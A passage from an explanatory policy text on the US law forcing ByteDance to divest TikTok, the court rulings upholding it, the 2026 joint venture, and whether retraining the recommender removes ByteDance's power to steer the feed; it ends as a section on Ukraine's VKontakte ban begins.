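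## The United States law forcing a sale and its test in court

PAFACA applies to an app because of who controls it, and doesn't require anyone to prove what its feed has shown or what a foreign government has ordered. The law stops applying only if the app is sold in a way that ends that control. The House of Representatives approved an early version in March 2024 by 352 votes to 65. The Senate passed the final version in April by 79 to 18, as part of a larger spending bill.

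### What the law requires

The law, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*), names ByteDance and TikTok and covers any app that either of them operates, including CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app. The President can add other apps on which people create accounts and share content, if they have more than a million monthly users and a "foreign adversary" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) controls them. Before adding an app, the President must publish a notice and send Congress a public report on the threat. Apps that exist mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt.

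The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in a foreign adversary country. A company also qualifies if people or companies based in such countries together own at least 20% of it, so three Chinese funds with 7% each would be enough. Even if their stake is smaller, the law covers the company if one of these owners can direct it.

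The 20% test depends on where an owner is based, not on citizenship. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, owns about 21% of the company but lives in Singapore, so his stake alone might not have met the test. This does not affect TikTok, because Congress named ByteDance in the law.

The main duties fall on other companies. App stores may not distribute or update a covered app in the United States, and hosting companies may not provide the servers that keep it running there. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $5,000 for each American user who gets, updates or uses the app as a result. An app store that went on serving half of TikTok's 170 million American users would risk:

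$5,000 × 85 million = $425 billion

Individual users face no penalty. By penalizing app stores and hosting companies, the law avoids a weakness of fines under the DSA. A hostile state may be willing to accept a fine on its own platform, but Apple, Google and Oracle have no reason to risk ruinous penalties for Beijing.

The prohibitions end once the owner completes a qualified divestiture, even after the deadline. To qualify, a sale must end the foreign adversary's control of the app and rule out any operational relationship between the American business and its former owner. This includes "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and data-sharing agreements. The President decides whether a sale qualifies after a review by several government agencies.

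An American company could therefore buy all of TikTok's American business and the sale would still fail the second condition if ByteDance's engineers went on updating the recommender. The law does not define "cooperation" or specify what evidence the President needs, and both gaps became important when the joint venture took over the American app in 2026.

TikTok's deadline was 19 January 2025, 270 days after the law passed. The President could postpone it once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that there was a path to a sale, significant progress toward it, and binding agreements to complete it.

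### Why Congress chose separation over supervision

By early 2024 the executive branch had turned down TikTok's draft security agreement because it did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted its own ability to check. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce reached a similar conclusion about Project Texas in *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), its report on the bill. The committee objected that engineers in China would still develop the recommender, and it expected that TikTok would have to keep sending American data there to update its models.

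By forcing a sale, Congress also avoided having to define a fair feed. Representative Mike Gallagher, one of the bill's sponsors, told the House that the bill dealt only with foreign adversary control, not with the content of speech. The Congressional Record published the debate as *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024).

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the committee, cited a message TikTok had shown users the week before, urging them to contact their representatives about the bill. Calls had flooded in, and she described this as a small taste of how the Chinese Communist Party could use the app. The episode showed how fast TikTok could mobilise people, but it is poor evidence of secret manipulation for a government, because the company had sent the message openly and to protect its own business.

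Thomas Massie, who led the opposition, thought the bill might be a "Trojan horse" that would let Presidents decide which apps and websites Americans could use. He asked why the bill needed an exemption for review sites if it covered only social media run by hostile states. Frank Pallone, who supported the bill, pointed out that it would still let China buy Americans' data from commercial brokers. Congress restricted those sales in a separate part of the same spending bill.

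### The appeals court accepts both reasons

TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts usually judge a law that burdens speech by one of two standards. Strict scrutiny normally applies when a law targets speech because of its content. The government must then have a compelling reason and show that no less restrictive measure would work about as well. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws. The government needs only an important reason, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

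The standard was difficult to choose because the government cited two harms. China could collect data on Americans, which is unrelated to what anyone posts. It could also secretly manipulate what Americans saw, which is much harder to separate from the content of the videos.

In December 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected the government's argument that the First Amendment did not apply at all. The court reasoned that selecting and arranging videos is a form of speech, and that TikTok's American subsidiary has free-speech rights even if its foreign parent, acting abroad, has none. Two of the three judges assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law, finding each of the government's reasons sufficient on its own.

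The judges supported the concern about data by citing China's record of hacking, including the theft of financial records on 147 million Americans from a credit-reporting agency. The government had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated content on TikTok in the United States, but the judges gave great weight to its prediction that TikTok would try to comply if China asked it to. They added that the First Amendment would forbid the American government to control a platform in this way, so ending a foreign government's power to do it served the amendment's values. The comparison is imperfect, because the amendment restrains American governments and does not oblige them to keep foreign ones out of public debate.

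TikTok also argued that the law took its property without compensation, partly because Chinese export rules hindered the sale of the recommender. The judges answered that China, not Congress, had created that obstacle, and that ByteDance could still sell the brand, the user base and the rest of the code. That reasoning resolves the legal claim, but a hostile state can still use its export rules to turn a forced sale into a ban.

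Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed that the law was constitutional but thought intermediate scrutiny was the right standard. In his view, even the concern about manipulation was not really about content, because Congress objected to secret Chinese control regardless of what China might use it to promote. China might even want to boost anti-Chinese videos from America, for example to justify hostile action against the United States. He also noted that the government had not asked the court to uphold the law on data protection alone. The Supreme Court upheld it on that ground alone six weeks later.

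### The Supreme Court relies on data alone

The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law unanimously a week later, two days before the deadline. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because the goal of keeping Americans' data from China is unrelated to what people say on the app.

TikTok objected that China was unlikely to demand the company's data because it had better ways to get such information. China's hacking record supports both sides, since it shows that China is eager for Americans' data and can get it without TikTok. The justices thought the government's fear was at least a reasonable inference, which was enough under intermediate scrutiny. They also saw no need to decide whether disclosure rules or the draft security agreement would have worked as well, because this standard lets the government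 choose among reasonable measures.

The users who sued objected that a law about data had no need to forbid cooperation over the recommender. The justices replied that ByteDance used American data to train the recommender in China, that it had earlier refused to stop, and that the government would struggle to monitor what data the companies shared. The Court therefore upheld the ban on cooperation, the clause that matters most for manipulation, as a data-protection measure.

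The justices never decided whether preventing manipulation could justify the law. They said the question made no difference because Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. As evidence, they cited the committee's report, which they thought was overwhelmingly about data, and noted that no legislator had disputed the risk to data. But the record is more mixed. The same report lists propaganda among the threats in its opening paragraph, and Rodgers began her speech to the House by calling TikTok "a valuable propaganda tool".

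Sonia Sotomayor, one of two justices who wrote separately, thought the Court should have decided that the First Amendment applied instead of merely assuming it. In her view, the law burdened TikTok's choices about what to show, restricted whom it could work with on its recommender even after a sale, and affected creators' right to associate with the publisher they preferred. She still agreed that the law was constitutional.

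Neil Gorsuch was more doubtful. He was glad that the Court had not endorsed the argument about manipulation, because "[o]ne man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" Newspapers also make choices that they don't explain to their readers. He had serious reservations about whether the law was content-neutral, and he welcomed the Court's refusal to consider evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see.

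The danger of spying persuaded Gorsuch. The app could copy a consenting user's whole contact list, including details of people who had never used TikTok, and a warning to users would not protect those people. Criminal penalties for staff in America would not deter Chinese agents. He said he did not know whether the law would achieve its aims.

### Laws aimed only at manipulation

The Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress may force a sale solely to stop a foreign state from influencing what a feed shows. It stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate analysis.

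Suppose a Chinese-owned video app kept all its American data in the United States and staff in China could not access it. That would remove the only danger the Supreme Court relied on, but the app's owner could still manipulate the feed. To force a sale, the government would have to justify it by the risk of manipulation, perhaps under strict scrutiny and with little public evidence.

The appeals court's reasoning would help the government, because the court found the risk of manipulation sufficient even under that standard, and PAFACA sends every challenge there. The Supreme Court could still disagree, so a company that solved the data problem might end up in a stronger legal position without having done anything about manipulation.

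### The free-speech objection

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign mail that officials considered "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The justices thought people would hesitate to put such a request on record. TikTok's users relied heavily on this case, arguing that if Americans may receive communist pamphlets from abroad, they may also choose a feed that Beijing might influence. PAFACA could restrict users more than the postal law restricted readers. A reader could still get the pamphlet by asking for it, but if ByteDance refused to sell, TikTok's users would lose the whole app, including millions of videos that had nothing to do with China.

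The government also asked the courts to accept this loss without public proof that China had manipulated what Americans saw. It submitted classified evidence, but both courts said they had decided on the public record alone. If a prediction is enough, a future administration could act against another foreign-owned platform because of what its owner might do.

The challengers argued that disclosure would restrict speech less than a forced sale. Congress could make TikTok report on how it promotes videos, for example, and the government could publicly answer any propaganda it found. The appeals court noted that Congress had considered several lesser measures, and inferred that Congress thought them inadequate because it hadn't adopted them. That is weak evidence, because most bills fail, often for reasons unrelated to their merits.

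Jane Bambauer, an American law professor, made a different argument against the government's case in Lawfare's *The TikTok Law and the Foreign Influence Boogeyman*, written before either court had ruled. She was willing to assume that China was trying to exploit TikTok against American interests, but argued that this didn't mean it would succeed, because people mostly believe what fits their existing views and a platform that stops giving users what they want will lose them. She concluded that Congress had no legitimate interest in protecting Americans from speech they had chosen to engage with. American political parties have at least as much reason as China to exploit voters' biases online, yet their speech gets the strongest protection the Constitution offers. She also thought the law might help China by suggesting that the American government regarded its voters as "mindless sheep".

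Besides Meta's 2020 trial of chronological feeds, Bambauer cited an experiment in which Facebook showed 60 million people a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had voted. Turnout was only 0.4% higher than among people who saw no reminder, and a version without the pictures had no detectable effect.

Her evidence is stronger against mass conversion than against a changed election result. Among 60 million people, 0.4% is up to 240,000 extra voters, and an owner who showed the reminder only to one party's supporters could swing a close race. The later trial of X's recommender also found a shift in views of the war in Ukraine, though not in party loyalties.

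Bambauer accepted that her conclusion could change if a platform spread a convincing falsehood just before an election, or if AI made it possible to tailor deception to each person. She thought the first was unlikely, because any manipulation broad enough to matter could also be detected quickly. That is plausible for a fake video of a candidate, but much less plausible for a 60–40 tilt on one issue, because outside auditors would need to watch tens of thousands of videos to find it.

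### Replies to the objection

The government's defenders say that the law regulates who controls TikTok, not which views appear on it. After a sale, as Srinivasan pointed out, the Chinese government could still post videos on TikTok, even through disguised accounts, and Americans could still watch them. China would lose only the power to decide secretly what the recommender promotes. This argument describes the law's text well, since nothing in it depends on what a video shows, but it is less convincing about the law's purpose. In its brief, the government named Taiwan as a subject on which China might use the app, and TikTok quoted members of Congress who disliked what they saw there. The judges, however, declined to infer the purpose of the whole law from stray remarks.

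The control argument also depends on a sale taking place. If China blocked the sale, a neutrally worded law would still remove a platform on which 170 million people speak.

The main objection to relying on disclosure is that the manipulation would be secret. People who received a communist pamphlet in 1965 knew what they were reading and could discount it. A TikTok user can't tell which videos a government has promoted, and neither critics nor the American government can answer a campaign they haven't noticed. A label saying that a Chinese company owns the app would tell most users what they already know. Requiring the company to report each promotion would be more useful, but it would depend on the honesty of the company under suspicion. This objection is strong against the measures the challengers proposed, but the courts did not consider whether disclosure backed by tamper-evident logs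 on servers outside ByteDance's control would work better.

Congress and Srinivasan both relied on history as well. The Radio Act of 1912 reserved radio licences for American citizens and companies. In 1927 Congress barred companies from holding licences if they had a foreign director or officer, or if a fifth of their shares were foreign-owned, a threshold close to PAFACA's. The Communications Act of 1934 extended the restrictions to companies with foreign-dominated parents, after the Navy warned that foreign-controlled stations could be used for spying and "subversive propaganda". More recently, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, has denied or revoked permission for several Chinese-controlled companies to operate communication lines in the United States.

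This history shows that the idea behind PAFACA was not new in 2024. It may not settle the constitutional question, though, because courts have long allowed more regulation of broadcasting than of other media. Srinivasan acknowledged the difference and pointed to the restrictions on wired lines, which are not broadcasting. But a company that carries telephone calls doesn't choose what its customers hear, so revoking its licence raises fewer questions about speech than forcing the sale of a recommender.

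### A year without enforcement

The government then did not enforce the law it had defended in court. President Biden had said he would not enforce the deadline, which fell on the day before he left office (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut down in the United States anyway, but it came back so quickly that many users did not notice, according to Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). Donald Trump, who had ordered ByteDance to sell in 2020, had since reversed his position and asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban (MTSU, *TikTok v. Garland*). Back in office, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he kept extending the pause until the joint venture took over in January 2026. PAFACA allows only one extension, which would have run out in April 2025. Under the law, the attorney general "shall"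 pursue violations, but the attorney general serves under the President, and the law gives nobody else the power to seek the fines. ByteDance therefore kept the American app for a year after the deadline, although two courts had upheld the law.

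## The joint venture that took over TikTok in the United States

ByteDance gave up majority ownership of TikTok's American business on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after PAFACA's deadline. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC (the joint venture), now runs the American feed, but ByteDance owns part of the company and licenses the recommender to it. ByteDance may still be able to change what Americans see, depending mainly on the terms of that licence, which the companies have not published.

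### Who owns and runs what

Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each own 15% of the joint venture, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance kept 19.9%, which makes it the largest single shareholder, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported. Together, ByteDance and these affiliates own about half. Beijing can't give orders to most of these investors, but those with money in ByteDance would lose money if Beijing punished the company.

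The seven directors, most of them American, include Shou Chew, who still runs TikTok globally for ByteDance. Fortune (2025) reported in September that ByteDance's director would not sit on the board's security committee. The only committee members named in the announcement are Raul Fernandez, who runs the technology company DXC, and David Scott of MGX. The joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its security chief, Will Farrell, both worked for TikTok and for the American data-security unit that became the joint venture.

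The joint venture stores American data in Oracle's cloud, sets the moderation rules, reviews source code with Oracle's help, and retrains the recommender on American data. ByteDance's other American subsidiaries still run advertising, e-commerce and marketing. They also manage the connection to the rest of TikTok, which lets Americans and foreigners watch each other's videos.

Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement closely resembles Project Texas, which ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Besides the ownership, the main change is Oracle's role. Under Project Texas, Oracle would have been a contractor, and a separate Source Code Inspector would have checked its reviews. Now Oracle owns part of the business it inspects and has an executive on the board. The announcement promises outside audits of privacy and cybersecurity, but it does not name anyone to check Oracle's review of the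 recommender.

### Why ByteDance licensed the recommender

ByteDance could not have sold the recommender without Beijing's permission. On 28 August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an executive order against TikTok, China's commerce ministry added "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis" to its list of restricted exports, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The change was closer to a veto than to the prohibition on selling the algorithm that a Taipei Times commentary (2025) describes. Companies can export restricted technology with a permit, but they can't export prohibited technology at all (China Daily).

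Licensing the recommender would not by itself have avoided China's export rule. The notice that China's commerce and science ministries issued in October 2026, published as Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), treats both licensing Chinese technology for use abroad and transferring its ownership as exports. Trump publicly thanked President Xi for approving the deal. A licence gives Beijing more influence than a sale would. After a sale, Americans would own the technology, and Beijing would have had only one chance to veto its export. Under a licence, ByteDance remains the owner and can attach conditions, and Beijing may get another say whenever a new version leaves China.

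The October notice also began a consultation on a longer list of export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The notice describes only additions, so the 2020 restriction on recommenders would stay and an outright sale would be no easier. The examples of prohibited AI in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) are models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve defence or core government work, neither of which resembles a video recommender.

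The draft could still affect the licence if a future version of TikTok's recommender used one of the listed technologies. ByteDance would then have to register the export before sending the new version to the joint venture, and might need a permit once the list took effect. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) quote the ministry's spokesperson as saying that installing a restricted large model abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or programming interface would not.

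Chinese and American rules therefore favor opposite arrangements. Under the draft, ByteDance would find it easiest to keep a restricted model on its own servers and give Americans access to it. PAFACA bars ByteDance from any part in operating the American recommender. Licensing the software and running it in Oracle's cloud is a compromise between the two, which is why its legality in the United States is disputed.

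### The deal and the conditions of the law

The table compares the deal with PAFACA's conditions for a qualified divestiture.

| Condition | What the deal provides | What remains unknown or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Owners based in foreign adversary countries hold less than 20% | ByteDance holds 19.9% | Whether any other investor is based in such a country, since another 0.1% would reach the limit |
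| No such owner can direct the company | ByteDance's executive has one of seven board seats | Whether the licence gives ByteDance influence that its shares do not |
| No cooperation on operating the recommender | The joint venture retrains, tests and updates it | How much help ByteDance provides along with the licence |
| No agreement to share data | Oracle stores the data, and ByteDance staff may not retrieve it directly | What information ByteDance's advertising and shopping businesses receive |
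| No other operational relationship | The joint venture has its own board and managers | ByteDance runs advertising, e-commerce, marketing and the links to the global app |
| The President finds that the sale qualifies, after a review by several agencies | Trump did so in September 2025, subject to final agreements | Whether a court will review the finding |

The ownership condition is the easiest to meet on paper. The ban on cooperation is harder to reconcile with the deal. Trump (2025) found in *Executive Order 14352* that the deal would prevent any operational relationship, partly because the joint venture would control the operation of the algorithms and code, but the order doesn't mention a licence.

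One defense of the finding is that PAFACA forbids ByteDance to help run the recommender, and using software that ByteDance wrote is not the same as running it with ByteDance. That reading is reasonable if ByteDance handed over one copy and left, but it becomes less convincing with each later update that ByteDance's engineers write. The order also requires American security partners to conduct "intense monitoring" of software updates, algorithms and data flows, which suggests that officials expected ByteDance's code to keep arriving. Congress had chosen a sale over Project Texas partly because it doubted that such monitoring would work.

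### The Justice Department's opinion

The government has defended the new arrangement at length in a legal opinion on another law, the No TikTok on Government Devices Act of 2022. The act bans TikTok from federal phones and computers, along with any successor developed or provided by ByteDance or "an entity owned by" it. In July 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* that the ban no longer applied.

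The opinion first reads "TikTok" in the 2022 law to mean the service with ties to ByteDance, not any app of that name. It then argues that ByteDance doesn't provide the new version, because the joint venture does, and didn't develop it, because the joint venture is retraining the recommender. That leaves the question of whether ByteDance "owns" the joint venture. The office decided that owning a company means having a controlling stake in it, for three reasons:

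- People call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta because he controls it, and wouldn't say the same of an ordinary shareholder.
- PAFACA tolerates foreign adversary stakes below 20%, and the two laws address much the same problem.
- The 2022 law was meant to stop leaks of government data, and a minority shareholder could not overturn the board's safeguards.

Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed this reading in its headline, which said that "owned" no longer meant "owned". The office acknowledged a serious counterargument, that Congress may have wanted a stricter rule for government phones, because the 2022 law, unlike PAFACA, has no exception for a sale. Still, lawyers do sometimes use "own" in the office's sense. The office's claim about who developed the app is weaker. Retraining changes a model's learned weights, not the code around it, so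 it doesn't make the joint venture the author of software that ByteDance wrote.

The office relied for its facts on a letter of 6 March 2026 from AnnaLou Tirol, the joint venture's general counsel. Tirol wrote that the joint venture operated independently and that ByteDance staff could not directly access or retrieve data from the secured American systems. She may be right, but she was writing for a company that wanted the ban lifted, and the opinion describes no government inspection that confirmed her claims. The office accepted that different facts could call its reading of "ownership" into question.

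The opinion quotes PAFACA's ban on cooperation over the recommender but doesn't discuss the licence or whether ByteDance's engineers still contribute code. It focuses on whether government data could leak, so it provides almost no evidence about whether ByteDance could still change the feed.

### Tan v. Trump

Two software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, asked the D.C. Circuit in March 2026 to declare the deal unlawful. They own shares in the parent companies of YouTube and Instagram, which compete with TikTok. A former employee of one of ByteDance's American entities joined them under the name John Doe because he feared that China would retaliate against his family. Their lawyer, Ballou (2026), argued in *Procedural Motions* that the deal leaves ByteDance with an operational relationship with the joint venture, because ByteDance licenses the recommender to it, runs some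 of the commercial business, and has its executive Chew on the board.

News reports and the joint venture's own announcement support those three facts, so the dispute about them is over what the law means. The petition's account of daily work, which draws on Doe's inside knowledge, consists of allegations that no court has tested. It alleges that:

- the joint venture has too few engineers and depends on ByteDance staff to maintain and develop the app;
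- it also uses ByteDance's lawyers, personnel staff and internal software;
- its data scientists work with ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of American data, and often send the results back;
- the two companies approve new features together, including one that collects users' precise location.

The alleged data sharing does not necessarily contradict Tirol's letter. If an American colleague runs the search and sends ByteDance's staff the totals, the staff have not accessed the data directly. But those totals could still help a propagandist learn which videos persuade which groups.

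Doe was in a position to know how the companies worked together, but he also has a stake in the outcome. He holds ByteDance stock units that he says the deal made less valuable, and he blames the arrangement for the loss of his job. TikTok's earlier statements support the claim about engineers. In May 2024 it told the same court that new engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it, and the deal closed 20 months later. TikTok had reason to exaggerate the difficulty because it was arguing that a sale was impossible, while the joint venture now has reason to understate it.

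Politico reported on 9 October 2026 that the joint venture still shared ByteDance tools and that the two companies had aligned policies. This fits the petition's description of the companies as still close. Sharing software for expense claims would not affect the feed, but sharing a tool for labelling or promoting videos could. Aligned moderation rules might only keep the app consistent across countries, but they could also bring a restriction that ByteDance wrote for its own reasons into the American feed, where the joint venture's moderators would apply it in good faith.

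The petitioners also point out that Apple and Google list a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app, and that the app has the same identification number in Apple's American store as in its Russian and Iraqi stores. Anyone can check these facts, and they are good evidence that the businesses remain connected. They are poor evidence about who controls the ranking, though, because the ranking runs on servers and the app only displays the videos.

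The petition also alleges that the administration passed over a $20 billion bid led by the businessman Frank McCourt in favour of the $14 billion deal, whose investors had enriched Trump or given to his political causes. The price may be low partly because the buyers only license the recommender and ByteDance kept much of the commercial side. If McCourt's bid was a real alternative, a fuller separation from ByteDance might have been possible, but the petition doesn't show that Beijing would have allowed it.

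The factual part of the petition says that ByteDance can still push propaganda, but gives no example of ByteDance promoting or suppressing a political subject since the deal. PAFACA doesn't require such an example, because a prohibited relationship is enough to disqualify the sale.

In May, the government asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding that question. It argued that the 90-day limit for challenges began with Trump's order of September 2025, and that the petitioners had not suffered harm that would let them sue. On 20 July the court left the motion to the judges who will hear the main arguments, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The clerk filed another order on 6 November, but as of 16 November the docket showed no ruling on the deal's legality.

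If the government wins on either procedural point, the courts may never decide whether the licence counts as cooperation. In his order, Trump says that only the attorney general may enforce PAFACA and directs the attorney general to defend the finding that the sale qualifies. The attorney general would therefore be responsible both for investigating a breach and for arguing that none had occurred.

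### What retraining can remove

Fortune (2025) reported in December that, according to a TikTok staff memo, retraining the recommender would keep the feed "free from outside manipulation". Retraining can remove some kinds of bias but not others.

Suppose ByteDance had biased the old model by throwing away half the likes on one side's videos, as in the earlier example. If the joint venture trains a new model from random weights on complete records of what users did, the new model will not inherit that bias.

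Starting from scratch is expensive, so engineers often begin with the old weights and continue training. Old biases then fade gradually. If each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between an old estimate and what the new data show, the share of the original error left after n rounds is:

share left = 0.9ⁿ

About 35% remains after 10 rounds and 12% after 20, but this decline applies only to subjects that appear in the new data. The model's treatment of a subject that Americans rarely watch may hardly change, and a hidden response to an unusual signal could survive if the new data never contain that signal.

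Retraining also doesn't change the settings that people choose. In the ranking formula, training changes the predicted responses, but staff set their weights and the multiplier. Suppose the weighted sum of predictions for a video about Taiwan is 0.20, and a hidden rule multiplies it by 0.5. The score is 0.10, so it ranks below another video with 0.15. The joint venture then retrains the model, which learns that Americans like the Taiwan video more than it had predicted, and the sum rises to 0.24. The score is now:

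0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12

The video still loses. Deleting the rule would put it first at once, with or without retraining.

Other parts of the system can survive in the same way, such as a list of accounts that the recommender must not promote, or a training goal that favours cheerful videos. Trump's order requires retraining recommendation models that use American user data. A classifier that labels videos by subject may need no user data, so the requirement might not cover it. If an old classifier wrongly labelled peaceful protests as violent and the system held those videos back, the retrained ranking model would never score them.

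The new training data can also carry over bias from ByteDance's feed, because people can react only to videos they have seen. If that feed rarely showed a subject, the data will contain few reactions to it, and a new model may keep ranking the subject low for lack of evidence that anyone wants to see it. Engineers can correct for this by showing some videos at random and recording how people respond, though this makes the feed slightly less entertaining.

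The joint venture has less control over foreign videos, because ByteDance still runs TikTok in most of the world. If ByteDance deleted a Taiwanese user's video before it reached the American system, the joint venture's recommender could not show it, however well the staff had trained the recommender. This problem matters less for videos that Americans post, because the joint venture has authority over moderation in the United States.

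Even a thorough clean-up covers only the software that exists at the time. If ByteDance later supplies a new way of gathering candidate videos, the joint venture has to inspect that code too, with all the difficulties Oracle faced under Project Texas.

### Who controls the next update

The licence would show much about how far the joint venture depends on ByteDance. A permanent licence to a full copy of the source code, with the right to change it, would come close to a sale. A licence that ByteDance could cancel at short notice would give the company leverage over the American owners even if its engineers never touched the feed. An official in Beijing could threaten to cut off the recommender unless the owners cooperated. The owners would at least know about such a threat, whereas they might not notice a hidden change to the code.

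The joint venture's independence also depends on who writes and approves updates. It may have the right to refuse any update, but that right is worth little if its engineers can't keep the system working without ByteDance's help. A regulator could test this by having the joint venture run and improve the recommender for 90 days with no contribution from ByteDance. If the feed kept working and the joint venture's staff could fix faults themselves, the claim of independence would be much more credible.

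Finally, a regulator would need a list of the accounts that can change the live settings by altering a multiplier, promoting a video by hand or blocking a subject. It would also need a tamper-evident record of how those accounts have been used. If only the joint venture's employees had such accounts, ByteDance could not quietly suppress videos about Taiwan during a crisis. It could still try to hide a bias in a later update, but that would take more planning and give inspectors a chance to find it.

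Under Trump's order, the attorney general receives information from the joint venture and its security partners, so the government may already know the answers. It could publish most of them without revealing source code.

### Whether the deal only moves the power to steer

Critics of the deal object that it gives the same power to new owners. Rowan Wilkinson argued in Chatham House's *Deal reached on TikTok* (2026) that American ownership does not fix the weaknesses of the world's information system. When Trump signed the order on the deal, he said he would make TikTok "100% MAGA" if he could, but that it would not favour his supporters over liberals (Popli (2025), in *Trump*).

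The investors' political ties give a specific reason for this worry. Ballou alleges that Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, hosted a fundraiser for Trump at $100,000 per person, and that Ellison's son was seeking the administration's approval to buy the media company Warner Bros. Discovery. The petition also says that the founder of the trading firm Susquehanna, another investor, gave $16 million to a group supporting Trump. Owners like these might favour an administration without being asked, if they expected to gain by it. The donations and business interests show a possible motive, but they don't show that anyone has changed the feed.

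American law would do little to stop the venture's owners from slanting the recommender. PAFACA deals with control by foreign adversaries, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that selecting and arranging videos is a form of speech, so an American owner who secretly favoured one party could probably claim constitutional protection. MGX holds one of the two named places on the security committee and, according to the petition, is backed by the United Arab Emirates' sovereign wealth fund. PAFACA's 20% limit does not apply to the Emirates because they are not on its list of adversaries.

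The deal's defenders can reply that an American owner can more easily refuse a government order. If the White House ordered Oracle to bury a subject, Oracle could publish the order and challenge it in court under the First Amendment. An engineer in Beijing who received a similar order from the Chinese intelligence services could face detention for obstructing it. The American press and Congress can also question the owners and put pressure on them, although neither can see the ranking settings.

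This reply is a good reason to prefer the new owners to ByteDance if the concern is a hostile state preparing for a war over Taiwan, but a much weaker reason for voters to stop worrying about the feed. If someone steered the recommender and shifted an evenly divided electorate by one percentage point, the effect on the result would be the same whether the order came from Beijing, Washington or an investor's office. The objection therefore supports rules for every large platform more than it supports leaving ByteDance in charge.

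### The complaints of January 2026

Within days of the takeover, users accused the new management of interfering with the feed. According to the petition, some could not search for certain topics, some videos appeared to have no viewers, and irrelevant foreign videos flooded people's feeds. One user reported seeing only videos in Russian, a language they didn't speak. The joint venture blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre. The petition accepts that explanation for the purpose of arguing that the buyers were incompetent, and cites no official finding of censorship.

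An outage could explain most of this. A recommender that loses access to a user's history has to show generic videos, which may be in any language, and a broken counter can show zero views on a video that thousands have watched. Failed searches are more ambiguous. If searches for recipes and football failed as often as searches for politics, and all of them worked again when the servers recovered, the cause was probably a fault. It would be hard to blame an outage if only searches for criticism of the government failed and they kept failing after the repairs.

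The joint venture's server logs could show whether it had a power failure or censored its critics, but users and researchers can't see them. A company that had censored its critics could also blame a power failure, and outsiders would struggle to tell that the explanation was false. New owners with nothing to hide therefore also have an interest in letting someone else check.

The checks the joint venture has announced would not do this. Its outside auditors will certify its privacy and cybersecurity programme against established standards, which cover matters such as who can log in and how the company protects stored data. The joint venture could pass these audits even if its feed favoured one party. It also promises transparency reports, but it will choose what goes into them unless a law specifies the contents.

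*The TikTok saga*, from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in platforms' terms, criticizes the American approach on related grounds, arguing that restricting a single platform sends users to less regulated services, fragments oversight and reduces transparency. Users were more likely to move to other services under a ban than under a deal that kept the app running. The transparency criticism still applies, because PAFACA doesn't give vetted researchers a right to obtain internal data from TikTok or any other platform, as the DSA does.

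A right for researchers to obtain data from the platform would be useful under any owner. They would need daily counts of how often the recommender showed each public video, a list of the videos that staff promoted, and a record of changes to the ranking. They wouldn't need users' names, and most wouldn't need the source code. Companies can reasonably object that detailed ranking data would help spammers, but vetting the researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires, would reduce that risk.

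Researchers with access to internal records could also check whether the change of ownership affected the feed. It is too late to set up test accounts to record the feed in 2025, before the sale, but TikTok's logs from that period may still exist. Researchers could use them for the before-and-after comparison with another country described earlier. That comparison gets harder with every month of logs the company deletes, so a legal duty to preserve them is more urgent than a decision about who may read them.

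## Blocking a platform, limiting foreign ownership or letting users choose the ranking

A government that distrusts a platform's owner can inspect the code or force a sale. It can also block the platform, apply one ownership rule to every platform, or let users choose a ranking supplied by someone other than the owner. Of these last three options, governments have used blocking the longest.

### Ukraine's ban on VKontakte

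In May 2017 Ukraine ordered internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. It was the second most visited social media site in Ukraine. Russia had annexed Crimea three years earlier and was backing separatists in eastern Ukraine, and the Ukrainian government saw the network as a tool for propaganda and surveillance. Ukrainians could still legally reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around a national block by routing traffic through another country.

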